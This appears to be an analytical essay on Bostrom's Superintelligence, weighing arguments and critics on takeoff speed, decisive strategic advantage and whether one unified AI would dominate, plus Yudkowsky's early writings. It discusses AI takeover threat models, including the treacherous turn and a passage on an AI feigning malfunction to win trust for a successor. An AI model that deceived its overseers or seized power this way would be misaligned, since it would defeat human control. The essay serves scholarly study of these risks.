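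The rest of his case is that effort will increase, because people invest more once a system looks promising and, after the crossover, the system itself contributes more and more. A participant in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, the thread on this chapter in Katja Grace's online reading group, thought most of the argument had to rest on this increase, since an AI can use up an overhang only once. The participant agreed that interest would grow, but pointed out that interest in all sorts of projects grows without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom gives no figures to show why AI would be different.

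### Fodor's charge of circularity

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor objects that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular, because each one works only if some part of the process is already fast. The two-subsystem case requires the general subsystem to be improving quickly. The narrow range of human intelligence shows that an AI has only a short distance to cover, but it could still cover that distance slowly. Content overhang shows that an AI could read a library quickly, but the speed of takeoff depends on how long researchers take to build each better AI.

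A commenter replied that distance and time should be at least somewhat related. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a short distance would take only a few days to cross. A better reply is that most of Bostrom's arguments are conditional, so they aren't circular. For example, if only a single insight is missing, the AI could leap past human level. But listing the conditions for a fast takeoff doesn't show that one is likely unless there is also reason to expect those conditions to hold, so Fodor is right that this part of the case is thin.

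He gives reasons to doubt some of the conditions. On the key insight, he says that AI research had progressed slowly but steadily for sixty years and that intelligence is too complicated for one idea to be enough. A commenter's impression was that progress had been quite jumpy. On hardware, he thinks that anyone with a promising AI would already be running it on the best machines available. Bostrom raises much the same possibility on page 77 as a reason not to exclude a slow takeoff.

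Fodor also argues that an AI would need experiments, factories, permits and lawyers, none of which it could get within a few hours. Much of this is about how soon an AI could take over the world, not how soon it becomes superintelligent. Bostrom agrees that growth takes longer when it depends on building things, and says new chip factories normally take several years to build.

The larger problem is that Fodor argues against a takeoff that lasts hours or days. Even if all his arguments are right, a takeoff could still last three years, and the conclusion on page 77 would still be correct.

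### Thorstad and the growth of intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a broader claim, that self-improving AIs will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a sustained period of accelerating growth. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and looks for it in this chapter.

He finds some of it plausible but inadequate. New technologies often improve quickly at first, so the first emulations probably would too, but that doesn't mean the improvement would continue all the way to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has taken us only so far. As for the key insight and the two subsystems, Thorstad says that Bostrom is restating the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it. (He describes the second case as an AI turning its general reasoning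 on its own design. In Bostrom's version, the general subsystem simply becomes good enough to be worth using.)

Thorstad's most specific objection is to the model in which capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Bostrom says this is roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer hardware, combined with progress in software. Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteenfold.

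Bostrom had partly anticipated this in an endnote. He says that the inputs to chip-making have risen, so Moore's law overstates the improvement per unit of effort, but that software progress may make up the difference.

The eighteenfold rise also matters less than it seems to, because Thorstad's figure is the effort needed for each *doubling*, while recalcitrance in the equation is the effort needed for each *unit* of improvement. If capacity doubles every two years for 43 years, it grows about three-million-fold, and the amount added per year grows by about as much. Effort rose only eighteenfold over the same period, so recalcitrance fell enormously, though slightly more slowly than 1/I. If the last row of the table used this slower fall, reaching 1,000 would take about 1.2 years.

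All of that treats hardware capacity as intelligence, however, and Thorstad's argument against doing so is stronger. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponentially more computing power brought only linear improvements. If each equal gain in intelligence takes more effort than the last, recalcitrance is rising, and Bostrom's model doesn't produce an explosion.

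A defender could question the measurements. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic: every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Bostrom doesn't say which of these counts as intelligence, and he warns that the equation is "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure the quantities in it. He therefore can't be refuted with chess ratings, but he also can't use Moore's law as evidence for a particular speed.

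Thorstad also overstates the chapter's confidence when he reports that Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff "highly likely". And the hypothesis he argues against requires more than a takeoff within years. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a partial reply to the philosophical critics, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It defends the weaker view that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways relevant to safety. Someone could accept most of Thorstad's objections and still hold that view.

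### The world before human-level AI

Garfinkel's brain-in-a-box criticism is about the years before the takeoff, a period Bostrom mostly sets aside deliberately. On page 62 he says that the time until human-level AI and the time from there to superintelligence are different questions, and that someone can have a strong view on the second while being agnostic about the first. In the preface he says that most of the book is about what happens afterwards.

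Bostrom does mention sudden arrival as a possibility. On page 68 he compares AI with brain emulation. Emulating an insect brain would show researchers roughly how far they still had to go, but AI may offer no such milestone. Researchers might seem lost until "an unexpected breakthrough" shows that the end is only a few steps away. The key-insight case on the next page combines a sudden emergence with an explosive aftermath. On page 74 he considers what would happen if human-level AI took the world by surprise. He qualifies each of these with an "if", a "may" or an "entirely possible", and doesn't argue that any of them is likely.

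On the first page of the first chapter, Bostrom writes that fairly minor changes to the brains of our ancestors led to a great leap in cognitive ability. This comparison with evolution, which Garfinkel had heard mostly in conversation, could support such an argument. But Bostrom uses it to introduce the history of economic growth, and doesn't infer that machines will make a similar leap.

In the chapter on the treacherous turn, however, Bostrom imagines AI systems improving gradually over years and decades. People use them to run trains, cars, robots and military vehicles. Accidents happen, and the public debates them. This scenario is hard to reconcile with the claim that he simply presumed a brain in a box.

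A subtler version of the charge is stronger. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* thread asked why a human-level AI that could read extremely fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and why the project wouldn't already have bought more hardware if it was cheap and helped. The participant wrote that the overhangs would be huge if AI appeared "fully formed at human-level", but that developers will probably use every source of improvement as soon as they can.

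Someone suggested in reply that weaker AIs might be unable to read, so the library only becomes useful at a certain point, but acknowledged that the overhang can't explain the sudden ability to read. Another suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers. That would make a big difference to a few people in a basement, but very little to a government project that already had all the computers it wanted.

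Bostrom says on page 71 that content recalcitrance will be low if the AI reaches human level without having had access to the material or without having been able to digest it. He doesn't say how likely that is. Yet the overhangs are among his main reasons for thinking that a takeoff could be fast. On page 74, he mentions doubling times of seconds and says that such growth might come from better algorithms or from exploiting an overhang of content or hardware.

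So a gradual run-up would weaken the case for a takeoff lasting days. It would also weaken the argument that human effort will surge once AI reaches human level, because investors would have noticed the promise of AI long before. It would weaken the case for a takeoff lasting years less, since the feedback after the crossover doesn't depend on unused resources. Bostrom says in an endnote that optimization power could drive a fast or moderate takeoff even if progress up to human level had been slow. Garfinkel's charge therefore applies to only some of the chapter's arguments. Bostrom doesn't assert sudden emergence, but the arguments for the most extreme speeds need something close to it.

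### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano's 2018 post arguing for a slow takeoff uses "slow" differently from this chapter, so the two don't contradict each other as directly as they seem to. AI Impacts quotes his definition next to Bostrom's. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with the one-year doubling that follows.

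In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concludes that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the economy. He expected the gap between the two to be years rather than months or decades, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

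The two definitions also measure different things. Bostrom times one system from human level to strong superintelligence. Christiano looks at the order in which the world economy reaches certain rates of growth, and his clock can start well before human level. Suppose that world output doubles between 2036 and 2040 and doubles again during 2041, the year in which an AI first reaches human level:

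- If that AI becomes strongly superintelligent by 2043, the takeoff is slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom.
- If it does so over a weekend in 2041, the takeoff is still slow for Christiano, but it is fast for Bostrom.

Conversely, a takeoff could be fast by Christiano's definition and slow by Bostrom's. A surprise breakthrough could make output double in one year, with no four-year doubling before it, but further progress could then be so hard that strong superintelligence takes another thirty years.

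AI Impacts describes takeoff differently again, as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. That includes the whole run-up that Bostrom's definition leaves out. In a diagram caption on page 63, though, Bostrom does list how much of the world economy will take part in a takeoff as a related question, distinct from how steep the takeoff will be.

Christiano opens *Takeoff speeds* with a long-running argument among futurists, in which "fast takeoff" means a breakthrough within a small group. He doesn't present the post as a reply to the book. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says that many people in the AI safety community strongly disagree with him and that he doesn't feel he really understands their view. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens *before* anyone builds powerful general AI, a period that Bostrom's chapter mostly leaves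 out. A reader could accept both Christiano's expectation of a slow takeoff and Bostrom's verdict on page 77 without contradiction.

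## Did Superintelligence assume a single unified agent?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. He also describes worlds that many AIs share, and superintelligences made up of many minds. But when he explains why the default outcome may be a catastrophe, he writes about one AI with one set of goals and no serious rivals. The claim that he assumed "a single unified agent" can therefore be true of some chapters but not others.

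### Can one project get far enough ahead?

Bostrom opens chapter 5 (pp. 78–90) by asking whether there will be one superintelligent power or many. His "first-cut analysis" compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

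To estimate typical lags, he looks at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union (pp. 80–82):

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Bostrom's estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
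| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The gap for the fusion bomb is longer than the dates suggest, presumably because the Soviet test of 1953 used a less advanced design. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

Six cases aren't many, and in half of them the gap was four months or less. Bombs and rockets also need factories, so Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be closer to AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. The academics were several years behind, but they didn't know they were in a race.

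Suppose that two projects are six months apart, and that a takeoff raises an AI's capability from 1 to 1,000. The value of the lead depends on how long the takeoff lasts and on whether growth speeds up along the way:

| Length of takeoff | Growth | The rival when the leader reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Any | Still five months from starting |
| Ten years | Steady doubling | At about 707 |
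| Ten years | Faster and faster | At about 28 |

In the four-week case, the leader has months to stop the rival. With steady growth over ten years, capability doubles about once a year, and the leader ends up only 1.4 times as capable as the rival, which is hardly enough to take over the world. The last row uses the accelerating model from Bostrom's chapter 4, stretched to ten years. Most of the improvement comes at the end, so the leader finishes about 36 times as capable as the rival. It is unclear whether that would be a decisive strategic advantage.

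Bostrom makes a similar point about a takeoff that lasts one year (pp. 82–83). In his example, an AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point where it starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. It then needs three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. He compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, with the gap between them widening once the first is over the top. By this reasoning, the simple rule on page 78 can fail, since a slow takeoff could still produce a single winner if it ended quickly.

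In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputes the view that trade with the leader, theft of its technology and coalitions against it keep any project from getting far ahead. A calculation that treats two projects as isolated leaves out these interactions. Bostrom agrees that imitation holds a leader back (p. 79), but he thinks a follower might fall too far behind to use the leader's advances. A leading AI might also keep secrets better than a company does, because it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe.

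Bostrom's wording about the likelihood of a single winner varies. In a moderate takeoff, the widening gap he describes is "a serious possibility" (p. 83). On page 95, a project that controls the first superintelligence would "probably" have a decisive strategic advantage. On page 104, it is "likely" that one project will get such an advantage in a fast or moderate takeoff, and on page 115 the first superintelligence "might well" get one. He doesn't explain why a moderate takeoff, which could go either way in chapter 5, probably has a single winner later in the book. He also gives no numbers. If "likely" means 70%, and a fast or moderate takeoff is itself 70% likely, the chance of a single winner by this route is 49%.

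Participants in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading-group thread on this chapter, argued about how big a lead would have to be to give a decisive strategic advantage. On one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this was too demanding, since an AI could concentrate on defeating the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that others would be more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the firm to rob the world. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional if change were slower.

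Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* thought that for one project to take over, either the effort going into it must grow by an unusual amount or the crossover must come at an unusual point. The participant found Bostrom's case too qualitative to show either. This seems right, since the lags in his table measure how long a second country took to build the same thing, not whether the first could outdo everyone else combined.

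### Would there be one ruler?

A project that could dominate the world might choose not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to achieve, a decisive military advantage (p. 87). Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and no singleton formed, although the American lead was one of the longest in the table.

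Bostrom thinks an AI would be less likely than people to hold back from seizing power (pp. 88–90). Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. A superintelligence might also be better at predicting what would happen if it tried, and with good enough technology it could disarm everyone without a war.

His other reason is about conspiracies. Suppose a hundred people could seize power together, and sixty of them shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and so on. All hundred can foresee this, so each has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom writes that this problem "would not apply to an AI system that constitutes a single unified agent" (p. 89). This is almost exactly the critics' phrase, but he uses it as a condition and doesn't say that every AI would meet it. A takeover by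 a government, or by a group of AIs with different goals, could still fail in this way.

A singleton need not be an AI, either. Bostrom's list of possible singletons on page 83 includes a set of global norms with effective enforcement, and even an alien overlord. In *What is a Singleton?*, he imagines a machine that rules the world almost unnoticed, guaranteeing security and leaving the inhabitants to get on with their lives. It might even encourage diversity if that helped it achieve its goals. Bostrom had made a similar point while at the London School of Economics, in an email headed *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*. He wrote that the singleton hypothesis does not specify which goals a singleton would have, and gave the example of letting humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

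His reasons for thinking a singleton more likely than not are mostly not about AI. People have organised themselves on larger and larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. If only a singleton can prevent arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonise space, support for one might build gradually, or after a terrible war. He does say a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could give a single agency the lead it needs to form a singleton, and that better surveillance would help. But he also says cryptography could make centralised control harder, and that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, with no neighbours to rescue it. Someone could accept all of this without expecting any one AI to get ahead.

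### The world with many AIs

Bostrom gives chapter 11 (pp. 159–184) to multipolar outcomes, starting with wages. If a firm can copy a digital worker as easily as a file, it will keep making copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. For example, if a digital translator costs $2,000 a year in computing, firms will add translators until one more would bring in only about $2,000. A human translator who charges $40,000 then keeps only the customers who particularly want a human. Bostrom describes the same process on page 72, where investors bid up the price of computers until running another copy costs about as much as the copy earns.

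People who own land, shares or computers could still become very rich because the whole economy would be growing quickly, but the digital workers probably wouldn't. Human populations have often grown until extra food fed more people instead of making anyone better off, and a population that can copy itself could grow much faster. Each worker might then earn just enough to keep running. Competition could also favour minds that only work over minds that enjoy themselves, or even over minds that are conscious. Bostrom titles one part of this discussion "Evolution is not necessarily up" (p. 173).

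He then asks whether such a world would last (pp. 176–184). Several powers might share control until a second technological leap puts one of them far ahead. For example, brain emulations might run the economy until one group builds a self-improving AI and conquers the rest. Large groups of copies might be so loyal to one another that they outcompete everyone who has to worry about being cheated by colleagues. Since all the powers would gain from avoiding wars, they might also sign a treaty, if they could agree on how to share the gains and check that everyone was complying.

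Bostrom does consider a world of many competing AIs. He thinks it could be bad and could later turn into a singleton. But he discusses it only after making his main case for catastrophe.

### Would a superintelligence be one mind?

In chapter 3, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence (pp. 53–58):

- *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
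- *Collective superintelligence* is many smaller minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology for communicating and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them at once.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees.

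MegaEarth is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but it isn't a unified agent, because it has no single set of goals and its inhabitants may be at war. Bostrom also describes a catastrophe in which no AI seizes power. He says a collective superintelligence might be good at business and technology but fail at a few essential things, such as guarding against existential risks, and collapse after a short burst of growth (p. 55).

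He adds that if the members of a collective become increasingly integrated, they may eventually form "a unified intellect" (p. 56), a single large mind. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. The passage also leaves open what the mind would want. Its parts could share all their information and still disagree about goals, as two departments might disagree about a budget.

Each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two (p. 58), so a world that starts with a collective superintelligence could end up with a quality superintelligence. An AI's owners can also run more copies of it by buying more computers (p. 72). "The AI" that goes through a takeoff might therefore be ten thousand copies, and whether they act as one agent depends on whether they keep the same goals.

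Chapter 10 is about what kind of system to build (pp. 145–158). A hospital that wants to cut its waiting times could use any of Bostrom's four kinds:

- An *oracle* answers questions. The hospital asks why patients wait so long, and the oracle explains.
- A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next. Staff tell it to rewrite the rota for June, and it does so and stops.
- A *sovereign* pursues a broad aim without waiting for orders. It manages admissions for years on end.
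- A *tool* has no goals of its own, like the scheduling software that hospitals already use.

Only the tool is meant not to be an agent. Bostrom doubts that people could replace general AI with a separate tool for every job. An economy has so many different tasks that writing special software for all of them would take too long, and some would change before the programmers had finished. He also warns that software which searches widely for solutions can find unintended ones, even if nobody gave it any goals, and he gives examples in a box on page 154.

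### Which AI is in the case for catastrophe?

On page 95, Bostrom turns from the project that builds an AI to the AI itself. He says the project would have a great source of power, but the more immediate power lies in the system. He then asks readers to suppose that this system wants to seize power in a world where it has no peers yet. Chapter 8 continues with the same AI. The outline of the argument for catastrophe (pp. 115–116) is about "the first superintelligence" and its goals, and in Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn, an AI "strikes, forms a singleton" and starts to remake the world according to its final values (p. 119). That definition includes a decisive lead, a single ruler and a single set of goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which reconstructs the book's central argument as a list of premises, also has one seed superintelligence that can take control of any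 resource on Earth.

Bostrom supports these claims to very different degrees. He spends most of chapter 5 on whether one project will get far ahead, and on page 116 he says there are still "loose ends", including whether a project could prevent its AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He says much less about why the AI would have one set of goals, so internal unity is the part of the critics' phrase closest to an unargued premise. The nearest he comes to arguing for it is on page 79, where he writes that an AI's modules "need not" have preferences that differ from those of the whole system. That shows a unified AI is possible, and perhaps that a project would want to build one, but not that the first superintelligence would be unified.

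Chapter 8 contains one small exception. Bostrom says an AI might let its makers shut it down if it expects them to build a successor with similar goals (p. 119). It might even malfunction in a way that makes them trust the next system more. Here the scheme passes from one AI to another, so only the goals have to stay the same.

The chapters on control, which come after chapter 8, are mostly about the same sort of AI. Its makers can confine it, limit its abilities, set tripwires or try to give it good goals. But in them Bostrom also considers keeping an AI in check by placing it among others of similar power (pp. 131–135), which works only if none of them can overpower the rest. In "Institution design" (pp. 202–207), he discusses systems whose parts are themselves agents, such as an organisation of brain emulations that supervise one another.

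Bostrom could have written mainly about one AI without thinking the alternatives improbable. On page 86 he says that activists may want to concentrate on situations where they can make the most difference, even if they think other situations are more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied similar reasoning to takeoff speed. They thought slow takeoffs would stay closer to the existing balance of power and leave more time for safety work, so they advised researchers to focus on fast takeoffs, where less work would be done overall and extra work would help more. Still, Bostrom calls a single winner "likely" on page 104, so this reasoning can't fully explain his emphasis.

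### Hanson's reading

In 2014, Robin Hanson read the book as being about a single software project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and within a few weeks becomes strong enough to take over. He thought Bostrom assumed, without argument, that this scenario was likely enough to discuss.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the main objection, which is Hanson's. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. That takes many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". To become better at everything, a project would have to improve thousands of modules while the rest of the world was also improving them and selling the results. He compares Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith building an entire industry by himself.

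This fits the book's most extreme case better than it fits the whole book. Bostrom allows for takeoffs of months or years, and his own example of a decisive lead takes a year. He can't rule out a lone hacker, but he also says AI might need a very large research programme, and that governments would probably nationalise a project they thought was close to a takeoff (pp. 83–84). Hanson also relied on Bostrom's takeoff diagram, but the summary in *Superintelligence 6* describes its curve as probably an example and not a prediction.

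Hanson's criticism is better supported when it comes to the single winner. He quotes a later passage in which Bostrom writes that a singleton is likely to emerge if there is no extensive collaboration before the takeoff. Brundage, who was more sympathetic, described the thesis of chapter 5 more weakly, as the claim that one project *might* get far enough ahead. The text supports both readings, because Bostrom's own wording ranges from "might" to "likely". Hanson goes too far in complaining that there is no argument, since chapter 5 contains one. But that argument is mainly about lags and secrecy, and it does little to explain how one project could innovate faster than the whole world.

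### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, whom Bostrom thanks in the book for advice, objected to the assumption of a single unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he says that studies of superintelligence have typically imagined an AI as a rational agent that pursues goals. He suggests looking instead at how people develop AI and what they use it for. People build systems to perform tasks, and AI research itself consists of tasks, such as preparing data, designing a model and testing it. As AI takes over more of these, progress speeds up across the whole industry, without any system having to rewrite itself.

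Drexler calls the result *comprehensive AI services*. One service might design drugs, another check contracts, and another build new services on request. Together they could do everything people would want a superintelligence to do, without any of them having plans for the world. He accepts that people could also build agents, but those agents would arrive in a world that already had superhuman services.

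Some of this is compatible with *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's collective superintelligence could include a network of services, and on pages 93 and 94 he imagines a specialised engineering AI that is brilliant at inventing new technology but has no other skills. Drexler rejects the AI of chapters 6 to 8, which he describes accurately.

Bostrom and Drexler disagree about whether specialised systems would be enough. Bostrom argued against tools because people could never write special software for so many changing tasks. Drexler proposes automating the writing of that software. If a service can produce a new accounting system in an afternoon, the number of tasks and how often they change matter much less.

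Bostrom has two other arguments that this doesn't answer. The first is that some problems may have so many interdependent parts that nobody can split them up and check the pieces separately, and a loose collective would do badly at those (p. 58). Planning a war might be an example. He also suspects that a brilliant engineering AI would need broad abilities to understand what its users want, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials (p. 95). If he is right, people would have a strong incentive to combine the services into something more like an agent. That would still be a prediction about what people will choose to build, and Drexler could accept it for a few tasks but reject it for most.

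Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about when to build superintelligence, so it bears more on speed than on the number of AIs. He compares carrying on as we are with building a superintelligence that either greatly lengthens people's lives or kills everyone. He thinks that, on many assumptions, it would be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. People can pause then only if they still control the system, and they might not after a takeoff lasting hours.

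## What did Yudkowsky and the other early authors claim?

Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff by a single AI much more openly than Bostrom did, and he started years earlier. He gave reasons for it in all his main texts, so he didn't assume it in the everyday sense. He was confident that a self-improving AI would make a huge leap, but less confident that only one AI would make it. In 2013 he left open whether the leap would take seconds or years.

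### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky drafted the earliest of these texts in August 2006. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Much of it is about *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals are good for people. How fast an AI grows matters for Friendly AI because a plan that works for a slow-growing AI might fail for a fast-growing one.

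Yudkowsky's main argument is about *recursive self-improvement*. A scientist can use one discovery to make the next, but her brain is still much like those of people ten thousand years ago. An AI could rewrite the code it thinks with. If that made it a better programmer, it could rewrite itself again more skillfully. He infers that an AI might suddenly become much more capable once it passes some threshold.

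He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. The physicists added uranium slowly, but once they passed that threshold, the reaction kept growing. Yudkowsky contrasts an AI in which each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average with one in which it leads to 1.0006. In the first, one improvement leads to about 1,670 in all before the process stops, while in the second the process can continue as long as there is something left to improve.

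The chain-reaction analogy explains how a small, smooth change in ability could have a sudden effect, but not how fast things would then go. If each improvement leads to an average of 1.0006 more, the number of improvements doubles about every 1,160 rounds. That is 19 hours if a round takes a minute, and 96 years if it takes a month. Yudkowsky expects events to move quickly because transistors, like atomic nuclei, work much faster than neurons, but that speed helps only with work that an AI can do by computing.

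Yudkowsky also gives other reasons why takeoff could be fast. One is the analogy with human evolution, which he discusses in a paragraph. Another is that a promising demonstration could attract enough money to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He also mentions that the range of human intelligence is narrow, an argument Bostrom later took from him, although Yudkowsky thought it implausible that an AI would approach and pass through that range at a constant rate.

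In the chapter, Yudkowsky writes, "I tend to assume arbitrarily large potential jumps for intelligence". He gives three reasons: the assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building AIs they don't understand, and he thinks such jumps are probable. Only the third is a claim about what will happen. The other two could justify planning for jumps even if they were unlikely. But later in the chapter he calls sharp jumps the most likely outcome, so he is predicting them as well as treating them as a case to prepare for.

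Yudkowsky also wanted plans that would survive an AI staying near human level for years, but he thought it was worse to be unprepared for a sudden leap. He argued that people who prepare for one decisive AI can switch to making sure that most AIs are Friendly if progress turns out to be slow, whereas people who plan to learn as they go won't have time if an AI leaps ahead. This argument understates the downside of preparing for a leap if doing so draws researchers away from learning what they can from weaker systems.

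Yudkowsky's claim about a single AI is more clearly about planning. He described a *first-mover effect*, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first reaches some threshold. Humans had this advantage over chimpanzees. He focused on the case where the first AI must be Friendly, and said that preparing for that case should leave people better off even if no first mover appeared.

The most extreme timing in the chapter concerns how fast an AI could gain power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins from laboratories and has molecular machines about a week later. He says this is just something he thought of. The takeover would be very fast, but the AI could have taken twenty years to become clever enough to begin it.

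### The debate with Hanson

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments about whether one AI would quickly outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky had to argue for a fast local takeoff rather than assume it, because Hanson rejected it.

The wiki entry *recursive self improvement* quotes an argument from Yudkowsky that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", and that a soft takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In Bostrom's later terms, steady growth needs recalcitrance that neither falls nor rises much, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

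But the world economy seems to have kept that balance for a long time. Yudkowsky (2013) raises this objection himself in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noting that world growth has been roughly exponential for decades, neither collapsing nor exploding. He answers that people have never been able to spend their gains on bigger brains or faster neurons. This difference is a good reason to expect AI to grow faster than we have, but it doesn't show that AI growth couldn't be steady.

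Hanson's main reply was that improvements spread. On this view, as Yudkowsky summarises it (Hanson hadn't confirmed that the summary was fair), any one AI is tiny beside an economy of seven billion people, so most of the progress in AI comes from outside it. Suppose that there are a thousand AI projects, and that each finds one improvement a week except for the leader, which finds ten. What happens next depends on trade:

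- *Nobody shares:* the leader improves ten times as fast as its rivals.
- *Everyone shares:* every project gets 1,009 improvements a week, and the leader gains no advantage.
- *Everyone shares except the leader:* the leader gets 1,009 and the others get 999, so its advantage is about 1%.

Yudkowsky accepted that sharing knowledge can help those who are behind catch up. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import knowledge others had already produced. But useful mutations in human ancestors never reached chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees fell further behind. Yudkowsky thought AI projects would be more like species than countries, because their designs were too different to exchange improvements easily. He admitted that Hanson had a reasonable argument for why this might change, and that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their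 authors shared ideas.

Garfinkel noted that Hanson also expected much faster growth. In work from 1998, Hanson had predicted that AI would eventually make the world economy double in between a month and a year. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was claiming to know too much by giving such a narrow forecast. He was sceptical of explosive growth without smarter minds, and thought that if human brains stayed the same, technology might change about as much this century as it did in the last.

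### The 2013 report

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky adds the time between rounds of fission to his 2008 comparison with a nuclear reactor. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the Chicago reactor came out late, and the reaction needed them to keep growing, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the early neutrons alone had been enough, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

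Waiting for someone to build a new chip factory would slow an AI's growth, much as waiting for delayed neutrons slows a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to avoid such delays by rewriting its code or renting more computers. An AI should also prefer small, quick gains to large, slow ones if it can repeat the quick ones. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested for a year, multiplies the starting amount by about 6,300, while an investment that pays a hundredfold once a year multiplies it by 100.

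He then describes a typical explosion, in which an AI project run by a hedge fund, university, company or government starts a series of self-improvements that doesn't level off. He writes that the time before the AI is superintelligent "might be months or years, or days or seconds". Some AIs might need centuries, but another project would overtake them unless every route was that slow. So Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" needn't be a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

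Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect large returns. Each further improvement in our ancestors' brains doesn't seem to have taken evolution ten times as long as the last, although he concedes that this is hard to measure. If steady outside pressure from natural selection could produce such gains, an AI that applied its growing intelligence to itself should improve faster and faster. He also thinks human minds are far from the best possible design, so there is no obvious reason for AI to get stuck just above our level. He also presents the opposing case, which is close to Thorstad's later argument about diminishing returns.

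Garfinkel's distinction between a jump *to* human-level AI and a jump *from* it is hard to apply here. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion could begin in an AI less intelligent than human computer scientists, if it could try far more changes than they could. Such an AI would pass through human level during the explosion, so one explosion would include both jumps. He was very unsure how capable an AI would have to be to start one. His median guess was well above an improved version of the optimisation software of the time, and well below a sped-up von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as a standard of human brilliance. He thought the next notable advance in AI design had far less than a 50% chance of starting an explosion.

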